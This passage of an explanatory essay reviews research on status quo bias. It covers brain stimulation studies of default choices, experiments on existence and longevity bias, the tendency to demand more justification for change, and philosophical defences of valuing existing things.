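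### The subthalamic nucleus

The scans showed more activity in the subthalamic nucleus when people rejected the default on a hard trial. This small structure deep in the brain helps control when we hold back or release an action. The right inferior frontal cortex was more active during hard decisions. Using a statistical model, Fleming and colleagues estimated that this frontal region influenced the subthalamic nucleus more strongly when people rejected the default.

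The nucleus may help people overcome the default by starting a deliberate response. But imaging is correlational, and the nucleus may instead have been holding back a response while people decided. The task also confounds the status quo with inaction, since accepting the default meant leaving the finger where it was and rejecting it meant moving. The activity could therefore relate to movement under uncertainty, whatever the default was.

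Doctors treat severe Parkinson's disease with electrodes that stimulate the subthalamic nucleus and disrupt its normal activity, so researchers could use the treatment to test these interpretations. Disrupting the nucleus should make people accept the default more often if it starts controlled responses, and less often if it inhibits action. In *Impact of the deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus on decision-making*, Galazki, Fleming and colleagues (2011) gave eight patients the default task with the stimulation on and off. The patients favoured the default on hard trials with stimulation off, as healthy people do, but this bias disappeared with stimulation on.

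This result favours inhibition, but it comes from a conference abstract about eight people and is at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). Stimulation also relieves the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and rejecting the default required a movement. Galazki and colleagues concluded that the nucleus normally gives people time to make a better decision, and that disrupting it makes them respond impulsively. Yet the patients performed better with stimulation on, which would be surprising if it made them impulsive.

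Later studies further support the idea that the nucleus delays choices to allow more time for deliberation. Herz, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation*, found that well-timed stimulation reduced the usual slowing on difficult trials. Pagnier, Asaad and Frank (2024) studied decisions about whether a reward was worth the effort. Stimulation lowered the amount of evidence patients needed before choosing, which made their decisions fast but inconsistent, while dopamine medication changed how they weighed benefits against costs. If the same applies to the tennis task, stimulation may have removed the bias by shortening deliberation, without changing how patients valued the default.

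Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Subthalamic stimulation causally modulates human voluntary decision-making to stay or go*, removed the default. On some trials, they let 11 patients choose freely whether to respond. Without stimulation, the patients chose not to respond 62% of the time. A half-second burst of stimulation shortly before the decision reduced this to 56%. The nucleus therefore seems to influence the choice between action and inaction even when there is no default to keep, so the 2011 result may have had little to do with the default. Wang and colleagues could not completely rule out that stimulation had this effect by relieving movement symptoms, although it did not noticeably speed up responses. The preference for inaction may also be partly a feature of the disease, since healthy people in similar tasks choose to act slightly more than half the time.

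Zaehle, Wagenbreth and colleagues, who included several of the researchers behind the 2011 abstract, also found in *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2017) that stimulation changed perceptual decisions. The effects varied between patients and depended on their cognitive abilities beforehand, so an average over eight people may not describe most patients well. The nucleus may also have more than one function. In *Unraveling the enigmatic role of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024), a commentary on recordings from monkeys, Yang describes distinct groups of neurons there whose activity fits different accounts of the nucleus's role in decisions.

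Reversing the keys would separate the default from inaction. If people had to move a finger to accept the default and keep still to reject it, those who truly prefer the default should still favor it on hard trials. If stimulation simply releases action, it should then make patients accept the default *more* often.

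## The assumption that what exists, or has lasted, is good

Regret, hassle and difficulty can stop people from making a change they believe would be an improvement. People may also not see the change as an improvement, because they think better of the current state simply for being current. An electricity customer might assume that a tariff they have had for years must be decent, and so see nothing to gain by switching. If existence alone improves people's opinion of something, they should rate it more highly even when they don't have to choose, act or pay.

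The psychologist Scott Eidelman and his colleagues have tested two forms of this assumption. Existence bias means treating something's existence as evidence that it is good. Longevity bias means rating something more highly the longer it has supposedly existed.

### Rating what exists

Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall introduced the idea that people assume what exists is good in *The existence bias* (2009), a set of five studies. *Status Quo Institution Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes their summary of the results. In the first two studies, people rated an existing state of affairs above an alternative. In the third, imagining an event made people think it more likely, and the more likely they thought it, the better they rated it. In the fourth, people found a form more attractive the more common the researchers said it was. The fifth extended the effect to taste.

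A later attempt to repeat one of these results failed. *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen, 2024) reused a 2009 design about university degree requirements. Some students read that their university required 32 credit hours in the main subject and might move to 38. Others read the reverse. No change would affect current students, so they had nothing personal to lose. The students then rated which requirement was "good", "right" and "the way things ought to be", and their answers hardly depended on which one was already in place.

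Only 90 students saw these two versions, so this is weak evidence against the bias. In two other experiments in the same paper, people did prefer whichever city council candidate was the incumbent and whichever law on billboards was already in force. These effects averaged a little under half a standard deviation, and a study with about 45 people per group would miss an effect of that size more than 40% of the time.

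A label may be enough to produce the effect. In *Loss aversion and status quo label bias* (2010), Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel found that people thought better of a policy when it was labelled "status quo". This is hard to explain by loss aversion alone, because a label takes nothing away from anybody. But loss aversion may still play a part, because the label may set the reference point from which people count losses. In a clearer test, people would rate one thing with no alternative to compare it with.

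### Rating what has lasted

Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall ran a test of this kind in 2010 as part of five studies of longevity, which Newswise summarises in *Longer is better we seem to think so*. In the first study, which again used degree requirements, students rated a requirement more highly the longer they believed it had been in place. Loss aversion could have contributed, because that study involved a possible change.

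In the second study, participants rated acupuncture without having to choose between options. The researchers wrote four descriptions that were identical except for how long people had supposedly practised acupuncture. The longer its supposed history, the higher participants rated it. They were not asked to replace acupuncture with anything, so they had no switching cost to avoid and no decision to regret.

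The other three studies looked at beauty and taste instead of usefulness. People found a painting more pleasing when they believed it was older, and a live oak tree too. In the last study, people tasted a piece of chocolate and liked it more if they believed it had been on the market longer. When the researchers asked why, people mostly mentioned taste, texture, sweetness and smell. Nobody mentioned how long the chocolate had been on the market or what other people preferred.

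*The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports a similar pattern for technology, from four studies with 2,454 American adults. The first study varied how old an unfamiliar technology was said to be, and people rated it more favourably if it supposedly dated from before they were born. In the others, people's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. A technology's track record is the same for everyone who rates it, so it can't by itself explain why older and younger people disagree, though other differences between generations might.

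### Demanding more reasons for change

People may also hold a proposed change to a higher standard than the existing arrangement, whether or not they prefer the existing one. Blanchar and colleagues measured this by asking people to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that keeping or changing something would need strong reasons or many reasons. In the election and billboard experiments, they also asked how much vetting each option would need.

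| | Degree requirement | Council election | Billboard law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for changing | 6.36 | 6.05 | 5.87 |
| Standard for keeping | 5.34 | 4.98 | 4.74 |
| Standardised difference (*d*) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Existing option liked more? | No | Yes | Yes |

Across seven samples totaling 535 people, the difference averaged *d* = 0.69. People who preferred the status quo more strongly also demanded more of the alternative (*r* = 0.39). That correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation between people, and it doesn't show which attitude came first. All the participants were American students, and Blanchar and colleagues did not preregister the studies. But they pooled every sample they had collected, so they did not leave out weak results.

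A third group in the degree experiment considered a new programme that had no requirement yet. These students set a standard of 5.56 for each option, close to the standard for keeping an existing requirement and well below the standard for changing one. People therefore seem to raise their standard for change more than they lower it for what already exists. Blanchar and colleagues note that the comparison isn't perfectly neutral, because other programmes already used both requirements.

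In the election experiment, students also picked five questions to put to the candidates from a list of twelve. On average they chose 2.88 for the challenger and 2.12 for the incumbent. They did not favour flattering questions for the incumbent or damaging ones for the challenger, so they weren't simply looking for reasons to keep the incumbent in office. Blanchar and colleagues think high standards led students to scrutinise the challenger. They write that students with higher standards for the challenger asked him more questions, but their table of correlations shows the reverse (*r* = −0.30). Students may just have been curious about the candidate with no record in office.

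The billboard experiment then tested how people weigh evidence. Participants saw findings in eight categories. In the lopsided versions, four categories favoured one law, two favoured the other and two were neutral. In the mixed version, three categories favoured each law. Participants then rated how well the evidence justified keeping the existing law and how well it justified changing it.

| Evidence | Keeping justified | Changing justified | Lead for keeping |
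|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured the existing law | 6.23 | 4.19 | 2.04 |
| Mixed | 5.95 | 4.95 | 1.00 |
| Favoured the alternative | 4.89 | 5.28 | −0.39 |

Blanchar and colleagues conclude that people interpret the same evidence differently depending on which law is in place. But the figures also fit a simpler account, in which the existing law started about a point ahead and people responded to evidence for change at least as much as to evidence against it. Compared with mixed evidence, evidence for the existing law increased its lead by about 1 point, and evidence for the alternative reduced it by about 1.4. Evidence that favored the alternative in four categories and the existing law in two was barely enough to close the gap.

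### Familiarity and loyalty to the system

People tend to like things more after repeated exposure to them, and what exists is usually what they have seen most, so in ordinary life it is hard to tell whether they favor something because it is familiar or because it exists. In these experiments, people were randomly assigned to believe that one option or another was in place, so familiarity should have been about equal across the groups. For example, people told that a city bans billboards should have seen about as many billboards, on average, as people told that it allows them.

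System justification theory offers a different explanation, that people are motivated to defend their society because it is reassuring to think that it is fair. This might explain attitudes to laws and politicians, but it hardly explains attitudes to chocolate or an oak tree. The theory also suggests that people should favour the status quo more strongly in their own community. Blanchar and colleagues set the council election either in the students' own city or in a distant one, and found no detectable difference in the standards the students set or in their preference for the incumbent. With 111 students, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

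The two explanations may still be connected. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, found that people who more readily equated age with goodness also saw social inequality as more legitimate. A general assumption that old things are good could lead people to accept inequality, but people who want to defend their society could also learn to value tradition.

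Not everyone seems to make this assumption. According to *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016), whether the two biases appear depends on how resistant a person is to change. In a reanalysis of earlier data, the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified more strongly as Republican. If the biases do vary this way, a study's average result depends partly on who takes part, and the biases look less like a universal mental shortcut than Eidelman's account suggests.

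### When survival is evidence

Preferring what has lasted can be reasonable, because bad things often disappear sooner than good ones. Suppose half of all new policies are good, and that each year a good policy has a 95% chance of surviving and a bad one 85%. After ten years, about 60% of the good policies and 20% of the bad ones remain, so a surviving policy has about a 75% chance of being good. Someone who knew nothing else about the policy would be right to think better of it because it had lasted.

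Inferring that a policy is good because it has lasted depends on good policies surviving better than bad ones. If bad policies survive just as well, the chance that a policy is good stays at 50% however old it is. *Science and sanity*, an article on misinformation, makes this objection to the claim that a medicine must work because people have used it for millennia. Practices that harm many people can last a long time if they benefit those in power, and foot-binding persisted among a class that could afford to have its women carried. *Status Quo Institution Bias* argues that better institutions have probably spread further, and that things people have adapted to their needs are probably better than random replacements, but that people are still too confident that their current institutions are well designed.

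Most of the experiments don't rule this inference out. A university may have had good reasons for its degree requirement, an incumbent has already won an election, and a treatment that people have used for centuries may have outlasted worse ones. It is also sensible to demand more reasons for changing a rule if the change causes disruption, even to other people.

The painting and the tree are better tests, since age is weak evidence of how good something looks. Even so, Eidelman and colleagues acknowledged that people might assume an old painting or tree had survived because others admired it. The chocolate study addressed this by letting people judge the chocolate directly by taste and asking for their reasons. Their stated reasons are only moderately convincing, because people don't always know what has influenced them. A chocolate that has sold for decades has also beaten some competitors,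 and it isn't foolish to take that into account when one bite isn't enough to be sure.

The 2009 study of imagined events avoids the problem more completely. An event that hasn't happened has no record of survival, and imagining it provides no new information about whether it would be good. If people still rate it more highly because it has come to seem more likely, they are making an error that can't be justified by appealing to survival.

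### Valuing a thing because it is already here

Some philosophers defend attachment to existing things even when their existence is no evidence of quality. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) questions the usual reason for calling the bias irrational. Many economists judge preferences only by whether they are informed, consistent and useful for getting what the person wants, but a fully informed person might still prefer the status quo. Nebel argues that calling this preference arbitrary amounts to claiming that existence is no reason to prefer something, which is inconsistent with a theory that derives all reasons from people's preferences.

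Nebel's positive argument builds on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have some reason to preserve an existing valuable thing, even if they could replace it with something equally good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel thinks Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. People may similarly care about a particular great painting or old university, and not just about how much value it contains.

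The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test for detecting irrational status quo bias. Suppose someone opposes raising human intelligence. Under the test, they must say whether they would also oppose lowering it and, if so, why the present level is best. If they can't explain, they are probably biased. They could reply, using Cohen's principle, that a change in either direction would damage an existing way of life that has value. Nebel accepts that the benefits of higher intelligence might still outweigh that damage.

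The defence covers few of the cases in which researchers have found the bias. It applies only to things that are valuable in themselves, and Nebel doubts that even the original Coca-Cola qualifies. In another of his examples, a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost or risk. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current side, and the same seems true of a degree requirement or a default insurance plan. Where the defence does apply, the value of the particular thing is one of its merits, so keeping it need not be status quo bias, if that means keeping something more often than its merits justify.

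The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. If people would feel attached to existing things whether or not they had good reason to, the feeling is poor evidence that they have one. Job's case doesn't settle the matter, because killing his children wronged them even if he had other children later. A purer test would be whether someone is willing to swap a painting for a slightly better one. Reluctance to swap might be a response to real value, but existence bias would also produce it.
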